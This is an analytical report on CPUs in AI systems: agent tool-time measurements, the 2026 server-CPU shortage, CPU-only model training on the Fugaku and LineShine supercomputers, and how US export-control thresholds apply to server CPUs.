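*A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025) timed five agent systems on a server with a 48-core Intel Emerald Rapids CPU and an NVIDIA B200 GPU. Running tools took up to 90.6% of the total time.

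| System | What its tools do | Time in tools |
|---|---|---|
| Haystack | Search a 305 GB document collection | 6.0–8.0 seconds, or 84.5–90.6% of the total |
| SWE-Agent | Run code | 43.8–78.7% of the total |
| ChemCrow | Find and download chemistry papers | 4.0–10.1 seconds, in tasks of 12.6–18.8 seconds |
| LangChain | Search the web and summarize pages | Up to 4.2 seconds for search and 3.5 for summaries |
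| Toolformer | Send calculations to WolframAlpha | 1.4–1.7 seconds, after a first model call of 1 second |

The 90.6% comes from an unusually CPU-heavy task. The document collection is too big for the GPU's memory, so the CPU searches it exhaustively, and the model then answers in under half a second. Approximate search would be faster, but an earlier study found that it made answers less accurate.

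The study counts some waiting time as tool processing on CPUs, even though the local CPU has little to do during these waits. WolframAlpha does its calculations on its own servers, and download speed depends on the network. Raj did the work as an intern at Intel, where Wang works, so the company had an interest in the result.

A study that also involved an Intel researcher found much less time spent on tools. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with open-weight models of 27 and 31 billion parameters on two H100s. Across five sets of tasks, tools took only 2 to 29% of the time and the model took the rest. Most other results lie between these extremes. Tools took 16 to 37% of the time in *SPORK* (2026) and 13 to 48% in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026). In *AgentCgroup* (2026), tools took 13 to 24%,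 but starting the agent and its container, which is also CPU work, took another 31 to 48%.

In the everyday use that Zhu and colleagues recorded, tools took 60% of the response time and the model 41%, with a slight overlap. The median tool call took 0.3 seconds, but the 4% of calls that lasted over a minute made up 85% of tool time. Some of these slow calls were questions to the user, and others started a second agent, which runs its own model on a GPU.

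Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found that work outside the language model took about as long as the model or longer in five of ten applications. A simulated desktop took over 70% of the time for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Experiments took 90% of the time for a machine-learning research agent, but they ran in containers with their own GPUs.

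These shares also depend on how fast the model runs. If the model takes 70 seconds of a 100-second task and a faster GPU halves the model's time, the tools' share rises from 30% to 46% even though the CPU does the same work. Faster GPUs therefore make the CPU a more common bottleneck.

### Waiting and computing

Long tool times do not necessarily mean that agents need more or faster CPUs. Adiletta and colleagues replayed 39 recorded tasks on an Intel desktop chip and measured only the time spent outside the GPU. Raising the clock speed 2.2-fold, from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, made a single agent's tasks only 1.15 times as fast. This suggests that only about a quarter of the time was computation that speeds up with the clock, and the rest was probably waiting. Giving the agent four cores instead of one helped by only 3 to 5%.

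Server CPUs matter more when many agents share a machine. Eight agents running at once got a 1.34-fold gain from the faster clock. In a revised version of their paper, Raj and colleagues increased the coding tasks on a server from 64 to 128. The average command took 53% longer on a 64-core Intel CPU and 94% longer on NVIDIA's 72-core Grace, while the average model call on an H200 GPU took only 6% longer. The GPU can batch the extra model calls, but the extra commands compete for the same CPU cores, and the GPU may have to wait for their results. GPUs cost more than CPUs, so an operator may save money by buying enough CPUs to keep the GPUs busy.

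Memory can also determine how many servers an operator needs. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a typical sandbox needed 0.8 GB at its peak, but compiling and testing a large project took up to 28 GB. A server with a terabyte of memory could hold over a thousand typical sandboxes but only about 35 of the largest. In practice, agents' sessions sat idle for minutes or hours between steps and kept their saved state, so an operator may run out of memory while its cores are mostly idle.

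The CPU's share of energy use varies as widely as its share of time. Raj and colleagues first reported that the CPU used up to 44% of dynamic energy, the energy that depends on the work being done. In the revised version of their paper, the CPU's share on a Grace and H200 system was 61% for document search. For coding, it was 10 to 16% with up to eight tasks at once and 33% with 128.

### How many CPUs for each GPU?

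Intel told investors in April 2026 that data centres had moved from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's multi-billion-dollar Graviton deal highlights intensifying CPU shortages in AI infrastructure* reports that Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, also said the ratio could reach one to one or shift further towards CPUs. NVIDIA's DGX H100 server already had a one-to-four ratio in 2022, with two CPUs for eight GPUs, but Intel's claim is about whole data centres, where the ratio also depends on how many servers without GPUs one counts as part of the AI system.

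Arm, which designs the processor cores in many phones and servers, estimates demand in cores rather than CPUs. In March 2026 its chief executive, Rene Haas, estimated that an AI data centre with one gigawatt of power has about 30 million CPU cores today and will need at least 120 million for agents, because he said agents query models more than 15 times as often as people do. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026) converts the current figure into about 300,000 CPUs alongside 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators. That is about one CPU for every two accelerators, twice Intel's ratio of CPUs to accelerators. If each CPU had 120 cores, 120 million cores would require a million CPUs, or about two per accelerator.

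The power these CPUs would need makes Arm's forecast harder to take literally. Arm's newest chip draws 2.2 watts per core, so 30 million cores would draw 66 megawatts and 120 million would draw 264. With Intel's Xeon 6980P, at 3.9 watts per core, 120 million cores would draw 468 megawatts, almost half the data centre's supply before counting memory and cooling. An operator with a full data centre would have to install fewer accelerators to make room for these CPUs, or put them elsewhere.

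The right ratio of CPU cores to GPUs also differs greatly between operators. Adiletta and colleagues cite a production system with nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs, or about a thousand cores per GPU, compared with Arm's estimate of 50 to 60 today. The system serves hundreds of AI applications, according to *SwarmX* (2026), which describes its scheduling software. Its operators valued being able to avoid adding GPUs when CPU work was the bottleneck.

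### Arm's AGI CPU and Meta's Graviton contract

Arm launched its own server chip, the AGI CPU, on March 24, 2026, after 35 years of licensing designs to other companies. The chip has 136 cores, draws 300 watts and reads memory at up to 845 GB per second. That matches a Xeon 6900P with its fastest memory, so the chip could run a language model for one user about as fast. But Arm sells it mainly for the support work around agents. Meta helped develop it, and OpenAI is another early customer.

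Arm (2026) advertises more than twice the performance per rack of servers with x86 chips, the type Intel and AMD make. The Next Platform notes that Arm did not name the competing chip or the workload. Arm expects $15 billion in revenue from its AGI CPUs by 2031. Demand passed $20 billion within six weeks of the launch, twice what Arm had planned to supply, according to Haas in Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026). Customers in a shortage often ask for more than they end up buying, so the $20 billion may overstate future sales.

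Meta's contract with Amazon is better evidence. In April 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use tens of millions of cores of Graviton, the CPU that Amazon designs for its cloud service, AWS. The newest version, Graviton5, has 192 cores, so 20 million cores would be about 104,000 chips. Tom's Hardware describes a multibillion-dollar deal that runs for at least three years, with most of the chips in the United States. Meta already had contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars for GPUs and other accelerators, and it signed this one specifically for CPUs.

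Meta says the cores are for "CPU-intensive workloads behind agentic AI", which sounds like support work. Amazon lists real-time reasoning, code generation, search and coordinating multi-step tasks. A language model normally does the reasoning and writes the code, so it is unclear from Amazon's list whether some of the chips will run models.

### Waits and prices

The shortage was already severe in China early in the year. UNIAN's *Після відеокарт, SSD і ОЗУ криза пам'яті дісталася й до процесорів* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Intel and AMD had warned customers of delays. In China, which provides over a fifth of Intel's revenue, Xeon prices had risen 10% and some buyers faced six-month waits. AMD quoted delivery times of 8 to 10 weeks. It could not get more chips from its manufacturer, TSMC, whose factories were full of orders from NVIDIA and other priority customers.

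By spring the delays had reached large Western companies. Dell and HP said that shortages were getting worse, and one server maker's waits had grown from two weeks to several months, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in *It's not just memory anymore* (Sims, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that server CPU prices had risen 10 to 20% since March. Intel had raised its prices in February and March, and it reportedly planned a third increase in May that would bring them to about 30% above their 2025 level.

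*Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, July 2026) described Chinese cloud and internet companies under pressure to commit to long-term CPU purchases. Two years earlier, Alibaba Cloud had advertised Xeons as an alternative to dedicated AI chips. Now server CPUs were scarce too, because of demand rather than export rules, which are hard to apply to a chip that almost every business uses.

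Intel was still short of chips in the autumn. Intel (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $7.3 billion for the third quarter, 78% more than a year earlier. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he was "disappointed" that the company had not met demand (Martin, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, 2026). Intel is moving production from PC chips to Xeons, but new capacity in Oregon for its current Xeons will not start until the second half of 2027, and a larger factory in Ireland will start by the end of that year (Tom's Hardware, *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs*, 2026).

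In mid-November, *Business development in the agentic AI era puts CPUs first* (Anthony, 2026) still described agents as driving demand for CPUs. In early December, the Oregon capacity was at least seven months away.

### What sales and spending data show

Intel and Arm both profit if customers believe they need more CPUs, so independent figures are valuable. Intel's revenue is more reliable than its forecasts, but it reflects higher prices as well as more chips. If average prices were 30% above the previous year's, revenue growth of 78% would mean about 37% more chips. That is fast for server CPUs but far below the fourfold increase in Arm's forecast. Demand may have grown faster than sales, since Intel could not fill all its orders.

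The market-research firm TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in worldwide server shipments in 2026 from 20% to 13%, according to Tom's Hardware, because of a shortage of the small chips that manage a server's power and monitor its condition. Manufacturers were waiting 35 to 40 weeks for these chips. Without them, a company cannot complete its servers even if it has all the CPUs and GPUs it needs. The shortage limited how many additional CPUs could go into service in 2026, so the lower forecast is not evidence of weak demand.

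The research firm CreditSights projects that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies will reach about $750 billion in 2026, 67% more than in 2025. Intel's data-centre revenue for the first three quarters was about $18.6 billion. Even if those five companies had bought all the data-centre products Intel sold, the purchases would amount to only about 3% of their capital spending over the same period. Including AMD and Arm-based chips would raise the CPU share, but AMD's data-centre figures combine CPUs with GPUs, so the increase can't be calculated from them.

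None of these figures gives the number of CPUs per GPU. The shortage is well established because both chipmakers and buyers such as Dell and HP reported it. Meta's contract also shows that at least one large buyer expects to need many more CPUs. The forecasts of one CPU per GPU or 120 million cores per gigawatt rely on claims by the companies that would sell the chips.

### How much of the demand is for running models

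No published figure separates CPUs that run models from CPUs that do support work, but the companies' explanations suggest that running models is a small part of the new demand. In Tom's Hardware's *‘CPUs are cool again,' Intel and AMD reporting spikes in CPU demand* (2026), Intel's Zinsner says agents need CPUs to coordinate heavy computation done by GPUs and other AI chips. Intel would have good reason to advertise CPUs as a replacement for GPUs if customers were using them that way on a large scale. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attributed the demand to "inference", which could mean running models or supporting the chips that run them.

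Adding CPUs to run models would also be a poor use of scarce chips and electricity, because CPUs have much less memory bandwidth than GPUs. If all 300,000 CPUs in Arm's one-gigawatt data centre read memory as fast as the AGI CPU and did nothing but run models, their combined bandwidth would be about 15% of that of 500,000 H100s, and about 3% of that of the same number of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs.

Agents' long conversations make CPU inference even harder. With 119,000 tokens in its cache, the 8-billion-parameter model would have to read about 24 GB from memory for each token it generates. A Xeon 6900P with standard memory could produce at most 26 tokens per second for a single user. Zhu and colleagues measured median speeds of 47 tokens per second for Claude and 34 for Codex, including the wait for the first token.

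Some of the new CPUs surely run small models, such as those that rank search results or check a larger model's output. Cloud companies also rent out CPUs without knowing exactly what customers do with them, so inference on CPUs could grow unnoticed. But the coding agents and assistants behind most of the new demand still run their main models on accelerators, and a company that buys a million more CPU cores for them will usually need more GPUs too.

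## Models trained on CPUs alone: Fugaku-LLM and LineShine

Two supercomputers, Fugaku in Japan and LineShine in China, contain no GPUs or other accelerators, yet researchers have used both to train models with billions of parameters. A single Xeon would need centuries to train the 8-billion-parameter example model, but Fugaku and LineShine have tens of thousands of chips and networks fast enough to keep them all working on one model. Their CPUs also have HBM, which very few server CPUs have.

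### Fugaku-LLM

Fugaku belongs to RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022. It has 158,976 nodes, each with 48 cores, 32 GB of HBM and a peak of 3.4 trillion 64-bit operations per second, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). Each node has one CPU, Fujitsu's A64FX, which has wide vector instructions but no matrix unit.

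In May 2024 a group that included the Tokyo Institute of Technology, RIKEN and Fujitsu released Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion parameters. The group trained it from scratch on 380 billion tokens, using 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes. By the training rule, this took 6 × 13 billion × 380 billion, or about 3 × 10^22, FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The thousand H100s in the earlier example would do the same training in 21 hours.

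Training Fugaku-LLM would have taken more than three and a half days even if Fugaku's nodes had run at their full 32-bit speed, which no training run reaches. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier cosmology model that ran at about 2% of peak speed on 16,384 A64FX chips. At 2%, training Fugaku-LLM would have taken six months. It probably ran at a higher percentage, because the cosmology model had only 7 million parameters and large matrix multiplications use a chip more fully.

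The developers moved Megatron-DeepSpeed, a widely used training package built for GPUs, to Fugaku and sped up the library that multiplies matrices. They also tuned the routines that combine results from many nodes to suit Fugaku's own network, Tofu.

The network mattered because no single node had enough memory to train the model. By the earlier estimate for a model of this size, the weights and optimizer state take 140 GB, more than four times a node's memory. The developers therefore gave different text to different groups of nodes, and within each group they divided the model's layers and individual matrices among the nodes. Each split saves memory or time but adds traffic between nodes.

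The developers trained Fugaku-LLM on CPUs partly because GPUs were scarce in 2023, when the project began, and Fugaku was already running. They also wanted to show that a CPU designed in Japan could train a large language model, and to have a model whose training data they controlled. About 60% of that data was Japanese, while most leading models had been trained mainly on English. Fugaku-LLM scored 5.5 out of 10 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, which was a good result for an open Japanese model at the time.

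Some supercomputing specialists doubted the all-CPU design from the start. In *Exascale's long shadow and the HPC being left behind*, Lockwood (2020) wrote that Fugaku's delivery had reopened an argument about whether a leading machine should use "power-inefficient, low-throughput technologies". Another all-CPU machine took first place six years later.

### LineShine and its LX2 chip

LineShine, a supercomputer at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 ranking in first place in June 2026. The ranking is updated twice a year and uses the Linpack benchmark, in which each computer solves a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. LineShine sustained 2.198 exaFLOP (2.198 × 10^18 operations) per second, or 80% of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The American machine El Capitan, which uses GPUs, came second with 1.809 exaFLOP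 per second. In November TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full LineShine machine has 22,680 nodes. Each node has two LX2 processors with 304 Arm cores each, for a total of 45,360 chips and 13.8 million cores. The main training runs used 20,480 nodes, with 40,960 chips and 12,451,840 cores. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* gives the number of cores as 2,451,840, which is missing the first digit.

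Every LX2 core has vector instructions and an SME matrix unit, Arm's counterpart to Intel's AMX. Zhang and colleagues put the chip's peak at 60.3 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers and 240 trillion with 16-bit bfloat16 numbers. The chip has 32 GB of HBM, which delivers 4 TB per second, and 256 GB of ordinary DDR memory. Dongarra reports that the chip draws 690 watts, about the same as an H100.

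Lockwood lists measured speeds of 450 GB per second for each of the chip's eight HBM stacks, or 3.6 TB per second in total, and 125 GB per second for the DDR attached to each of its two dies. A program that keeps its data in DDR instead of HBM can therefore run at about a fourteenth of the possible speed.

TOP500 does not name the chip's manufacturer, and Dongarra notes that the fabrication process is also undisclosed. Matsuoka says Huawei designed the LX2, and Lockwood lists Huawei mathematics and communication libraries among the machine's software.

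### Training an Earth-observation model

Zhang and colleagues used LineShine to train a 6.3-billion-parameter model that reconstructs satellite images from very small files. They aim to shrink the data by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Satellites photograph the same places repeatedly, so a model that has learned what those places usually look like can fill in much of the missing detail. Like many image generators, the model uses the same basic design as language models.

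Training on 40,960 chips sustained 1.54 exaFLOP per second in bfloat16, or 15.7% of the chips' combined peak, compared with 41% for the H100s in Meta's Llama 3 run. The rate was 2.16 exaFLOP per second when counting only the time spent on the model's arithmetic, not on communication or data loading.

Reaching even 15.7% required a lot of new software. The next table shows how long one training step took on a single node as the researchers added each improvement.

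| Software | Time per step | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's matrix library | 51.3 s | 1 |
| Better use of HBM | 26.3 s | 1.9 times |
| New routines for the matrix and vector units | 7.7 s | 6.7 times |
| Faster communication | 6.1 s | 8.4 times |
| Less waiting for PyTorch | 5.0 s | 10.3 times |

The HBM was too small to hold everything needed for training. Scaled from the 13-billion-parameter example, the model's weights and optimizer state take about 68 GB, while a node has 64 GB of HBM, and training also has to store activations. The researchers kept most data in DDR and reserved the HBM for results that the chip would soon need again. In the forward pass, they put only the output of the attention layers in HBM. In the backward pass, they put nearly all results there, because most are needed only briefly.

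Read speed also depended on where the data was stored. A group of 38 cores reads its own HBM at 450 GB per second but HBM on the node's other chip at only 45. The researchers therefore ran a separate process on each group and gave each process its own share of the data.

The largest gain came from new matrix routines, which keep blocks of a matrix in the cache and reuse them as often as possible. PyTorch tasks such as allocating memory and launching the next operation also took up about 24% of the running time. Moving these tasks to a separate thread cut that share to 1.9%.

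These results show how fast LineShine can train, but not that it has trained a large model from start to finish. The researchers ran 20 steps for each speed measurement and averaged the last ten. At full scale a step takes six to seven seconds, so each 20-step run lasted a little over two minutes.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that models learn better when trained on the full machine. Starting from an already trained model, the full machine reached a given error in 50 steps, while four nodes had not reached it after more than 5,000. But the full machine has 5,120 times as many nodes, and each node processes the same amount of data per step. In 50 steps it processed about 50 times as much data as the four nodes did in 5,000, so we would expect it to reach a lower error.

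### How long a frontier-scale run would take

An H100 at 40% of its peak sustains about 396 trillion operations per second. LineShine's 1.54 exaFLOP per second therefore equals the output of about 3,900 H100s, and each LX2 does roughly a tenth of the work of an H100. At that rate, LineShine could repeat the Fugaku-LLM training run in just over five hours and train the 8-billion-parameter example model in five and a half days.

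Laws on advanced AI often use 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as thresholds. Dividing them by the training rate gives the time LineShine would need:

| Hardware | ExaFLOP per second | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,960 LX2 chips, as measured | 1.54 | 75 days | 2 years |
| All 45,360 LX2 chips, at 40% of peak | 4.35 | 27 days | 9 months |
| 200,000 H100s, at 40% of peak | 79 | 35 hours | 15 days |

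The second row assumes software as good as the best GPU software, which nobody has yet written for the LX2. The third row is close to the size of Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI, which according to Matsuoka has more than 200,000 accelerators and uses about 300 megawatts. LineShine could have trained the largest Llama 3 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, in a little over nine months. It could therefore plausibly reproduce a leading model of 2024, but not compete with the largest training runs of 2026.

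A real run could be slower than the table suggests. Reaching 10^25 FLOP with a 6.3-billion-parameter model would take about 265 trillion tokens, seven times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. A sensible developer would instead train a much larger model on less data, and a larger model is harder to divide among chips.

The batch size would also have to change. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 252 million tokens (here, pieces of images), or about 6,150 per chip. With the 16-million-token batches of Llama 3, each chip would get only about 390 tokens, and the chips would have to exchange gradients about 16 times as often for the same amount of arithmetic.

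LineShine can handle network traffic between chips better than most machines. Its network provides 800 gigabits per second for each chip, twice what Meta gave each H100, and each chip does a tenth as much arithmetic as an H100. Traffic might therefore slow the training of a large language model less than the batch sizes imply.

It is harder to judge whether LineShine could run reliably for 75 days. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, and the LineShine run would use two and a half times as many chips. Dongarra describes a drug-screening campaign on the same 20,480 nodes, which is encouraging, but it took only 22.6 hours.

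GPUs do not always reach 40% either. Zhang and colleagues list a run on 6,144 H100s that reached only 23% of peak and 1.42 exaFLOP per second, slightly less than LineShine. A better-tuned run on 12,288 of NVIDIA's older A100s reached 55% and 2.17 exaFLOP per second.

### Electricity and low-precision arithmetic

LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts while running Linpack. The 40,960 chips in the training run are about nine-tenths of the machine. If training draws as much power per chip as Linpack, a 75-day run would use around 69 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $5.5 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

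Counting only the processors, the LX2 chips would need about 51 gigawatt-hours, ten times the roughly 5 that 3,900 H100s would need. Part of the gap is due to the H100's peak performance per watt, which is four times the LX2's. The rest comes from how much of their peak performance the software reaches, and better software could close only that part.

The gap is much smaller on Linpack. LineShine performs 52 billion operations per second per watt and El Capitan performs 61 billion, so LineShine is only 15% less efficient. However, Linpack requires 64-bit numbers, and AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

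A related benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets a machine do most of the calculation at lower precision and then correct the answer. In June, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaFLOP per second, behind El Capitan (16.7), Aurora (11.6) and Frontier (11.4), all of which use GPUs. If each machine draws as much power as it does on Linpack, El Capitan is three times as efficient as LineShine on this test.

The matrix units in LineShine's LX2 chips are four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. LineShine gained a factor of 3.6 over its Linpack score, so it used most of the extra speed that its chips offer. Harold (2026), in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*, is therefore not quite right to treat the result as a sign that the machine has no dedicated low-precision hardware. El Capitan gained a factor of 9.2 because its designers gave low-precision arithmetic a much larger share of the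 chip.

Judging by its training results, LineShine could reach 10^25 FLOP in 75 days, which makes it an AI supercomputer by the standards of 2023, though a very inefficient one. Harold therefore overstates the effect of export controls when he concludes that they have so far stopped China from building an AI supercomputer, though not from building a supercomputer.

### Is the LX2 still a CPU?

The LX2 is a CPU by the usual definition. It runs Linux and ordinary compiled programs on standard Arm cores, and unlike a GPU, it does not need a host CPU to start it or send it work. Its matrix units are part of its cores, and a program uses them through instructions in the same sequence as the rest of its code.

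The definition is little help in judging what the chip can do for AI, so the next table compares its theoretical peaks with those of chips sold as CPUs and as GPUs. The figures for AMD's MI300X come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

| Chip | Type | 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A64FX (Fugaku) | CPU | 13.5 trillion | 1 TB/s |
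| Xeon 6980P | CPU | About 390 trillion | 0.6–0.8 TB/s |
| LX2 (LineShine) | CPU | 240 trillion | 4 TB/s |
| H100 | GPU | 989 trillion | 3.4 TB/s |
| MI300X | GPU | 1,307 trillion | 5.3 TB/s |

The LX2 differs from an ordinary server CPU because of its HBM, not its matrix units, since the Xeon's theoretical peak is higher. With 8-bit weights, the 8-billion-parameter example model takes 8 GB, or 1 GB for each of the LX2's eight groups of cores, which fits easily in their HBM. At the measured 3.6 TB per second, the ceiling on decoding for one user is 450 tokens per second, close to the H100's ceiling of about 420 and far above the 77 for the Xeon with standard memory.

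For training, the LX2 falls between the two groups. It sustained 38 trillion operations per second, close to the 40 trillion that Lin and colleagues cite for a Granite Rapids Xeon. But the Xeon's figure was measured on matrix arithmetic, while the LX2 kept up its rate across a whole training step while coordinating with 40,959 other chips.

The LX2 also shares the accelerators' main weakness, limited memory capacity. Its fast memory holds only 32 GB, less than half as much as an H100's. Ordinary programs run on the LX2 unchanged, but it is harder to program well than a normal CPU. Zhang and colleagues had to write their own matrix routines and decide which data to keep in fast memory, much as GPU programmers do.

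GPU makers have also blurred the distinction between CPUs and GPUs by adding CPU cores to their chips. El Capitan's MI300A chips combine 24 ordinary CPU cores with a GPU in one package. More than 99% of El Capitan's performance still comes from the GPUs, according to a presentation by Dongarra published by Argonne National Laboratory (2026).

Peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips are better guides to a chip's usefulness for AI than whether it is called a CPU or a GPU. By those measures, the LX2 is closer to a 2020 data-centre GPU than to a web server's processor, and large numbers of LX2s would be far more useful to an AI developer than the same number of ordinary CPUs.

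### "Do We Still Need GPUs?"

In *Do We Still Need GPUs?* (2026), Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler of ETH Zurich and Matsuoka argue that more machines should be built like LineShine. The short paper has a longer companion on CPUs with matrix units. Matsuoka summarizes the design they favour as a general-purpose CPU with matrix units that draws data from both HBM in the same package and DDR. He describes the LX2 as exactly this kind of chip and as a descendant of the A64FX.

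The argument is persuasive because CPUs can have matrix units and HBM too. A machine that uses only such CPUs avoids the data copying and more complicated code that CSET described. According to Tom's Hardware, this helps most with scientific work that mixes simulation and AI. Dongarra gives the example of a climate model on LineShine that needed 62% less computation because it used AI for some physical processes.

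Matsuoka also notes that the LX2 uses HBM made in China, so its price does not depend on the global memory shortage. The chip runs standard Arm software and doesn't need CUDA. He considers LineShine evidence that a national programme can take this approach at full scale, but not yet evidence that the approach makes AI cheaper to run. He estimates that the machine is a few years behind on the measures that matter for AI and that its HBM is generations behind the latest.

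Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct comparison in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. They trained a model with 11.5 billion parameters, 2.9 billion of them active at a time, to predict the forces between atoms. They ran it on about 12.4 million Arm cores, which matches the core count of LineShine's 40,960 chips, and on another supercomputer with about 45,000 GPUs.

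| | CPU machine | GPU machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.20 exaFLOP/s | 1.05 exaFLOP/s |
| Share of peak | 24% | 36% |
| Speed per chip | 29 trillion/s | 23 trillion/s |

The CPUs were slightly faster than the GPUs, although they used a smaller share of their peak performance. At the throughput Zhou and colleagues report, one pass through their 473 million training examples would take about ten hours on the CPUs and eleven on the GPUs.

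This comparison favours CPUs, however. The model needs 32-bit numbers to predict forces accurately, so the GPUs could not use the 16-bit arithmetic at which they perform best. The GPUs were also not especially fast, since their peak works out at about 66 trillion 32-bit operations per second each, compared with 121 trillion for an LX2. The result suggests that CPUs with matrix units can suit some scientific models, but a developer of language models would use 16 bits or fewer and could choose better GPUs.

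Critics mostly object to the electricity use and cost of CPU-only machines. Tom's Hardware expects these machines to remain less efficient and slower at AI arithmetic than those with accelerators, and the chips' specifications are consistent with this. The MI300X draws 750 watts, 9% more than the LX2, and has more than five times the LX2's peak 16-bit speed. Part of the LX2's chip area and power goes to its 304 general-purpose cores.

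The LX2 may have been made on an older process than the one TSMC used for AMD's and NVIDIA's chips, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the LX2's design and how much from its manufacturing. A CPU built on the same process as an H100 might have a much smaller disadvantage.

Purchase cost is probably a greater obstacle than electricity. The ETH researchers priced an H100 at $30,000, so 3,900 of them would cost $117 million. To match that at LineShine's measured training speed, each of its 40,960 LX2 chips would have to cost less than $2,900, but the same researchers priced a Xeon without HBM at $10,710. A company that can buy GPUs therefore has little reason to train on such a machine, though a government may accept the higher price if it cannot buy enough GPUs or wants the same computer for weather forecasts and engineering.

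In August 2025, RIKEN announced that Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, will combine Fujitsu CPUs with NVIDIA GPUs rather than use CPUs alone, even though Matsuoka heads the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku.

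## US export controls on AI chips and the CPUs they catch

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, aimed these controls at GPUs and other accelerators. But the rule classifies chips mainly by how much arithmetic they can do, and matrix units have increased that capacity in CPUs so much that some of Intel's Xeons now exceed the thresholds. BIS has not made clear whether it intends to control them.

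### The text of the rule

US law gives each type of controlled product an export control classification number (ECCN), and the number for AI chips is 3A090. The two main paragraphs of that entry, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, date from October 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced a more complicated test. They use two measures defined in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

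Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. Doubling the speed by halving the bit length therefore leaves TPP unchanged. For example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip has different TPPs at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

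Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres. This measure makes it harder to avoid the rule by replacing one big chip with several small ones.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

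A data-centre chip in 3A090.a needs a full licence to export to China. One in 3A090.b may qualify for an expedited procedure called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), in which the exporter notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days for an answer. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), officials consider the quantity, the buyer and the intended use before approving an export, and each notification can name only one end user.

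A chip is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. This exemption covers laptop and desktop CPUs but not server Xeons, which Intel designs and markets for data centres.

A note to the rule lists covered types of chip, including GPUs, Google's TPUs, neural processors, vision processors and custom chips, but not CPUs. However, the note uses the word "include", which normally introduces examples rather than a complete list. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published the main study of this question in August 2024, therefore concludes that any CPU above the thresholds needs a licence.

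The text leaves some room for the opposite reading. A later note refers to chips "excluded" by the note that contains the list, and a list of examples could not exclude anything. CSET also notes that BIS named general-purpose processors in a separate, broader anti-terrorism control that it updated at the same time. BIS evidently could have named CPUs in 3A090 too. Either it did not mean to include them, or it did not expect any CPU to reach the thresholds for years.

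### Working out a CPU's TPP

GPU makers advertise peak operations per second, but CPU makers rarely do. CSET calculates the figure from the chip's specifications:

- operations per second = operations per core per cycle × cores × cycles per second
- TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

With AMX, Intel's matrix unit, each core can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. The Xeon 6980P has 128 cores, so it can perform 262,144 per cycle. At just under 3 billion cycles per second (3 gigahertz), that gives the 784 trillion operations per second that *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* lists for Granite Rapids. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 6,272, which is 31% above the 4,800 threshold.

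The result depends on which clock speed is used in the formula. A CPU has a base clock, which it can sustain under heavy load, and faster "boost" clocks, which it reaches when power and temperature allow. The 128-core chip crosses the 4,800 TPP threshold at 2.29 gigahertz. At its base clock of 2.0 gigahertz, its TPP is 4,194, which would put it in the milder class, 3A090.b, as long as its logic dies cover less than about 2,600 square millimetres. BIS asks for the highest speed "theoretically possible", which favours a boost clock. CSET uses the advertised all-core boost speed when it can find one, and has asked BIS to set a standard for CPUs.

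Performance density matters less for CPUs than for GPUs. BIS counts the area of the whole logic die, including any memory on it, so a server CPU's large caches add area without adding TPP.

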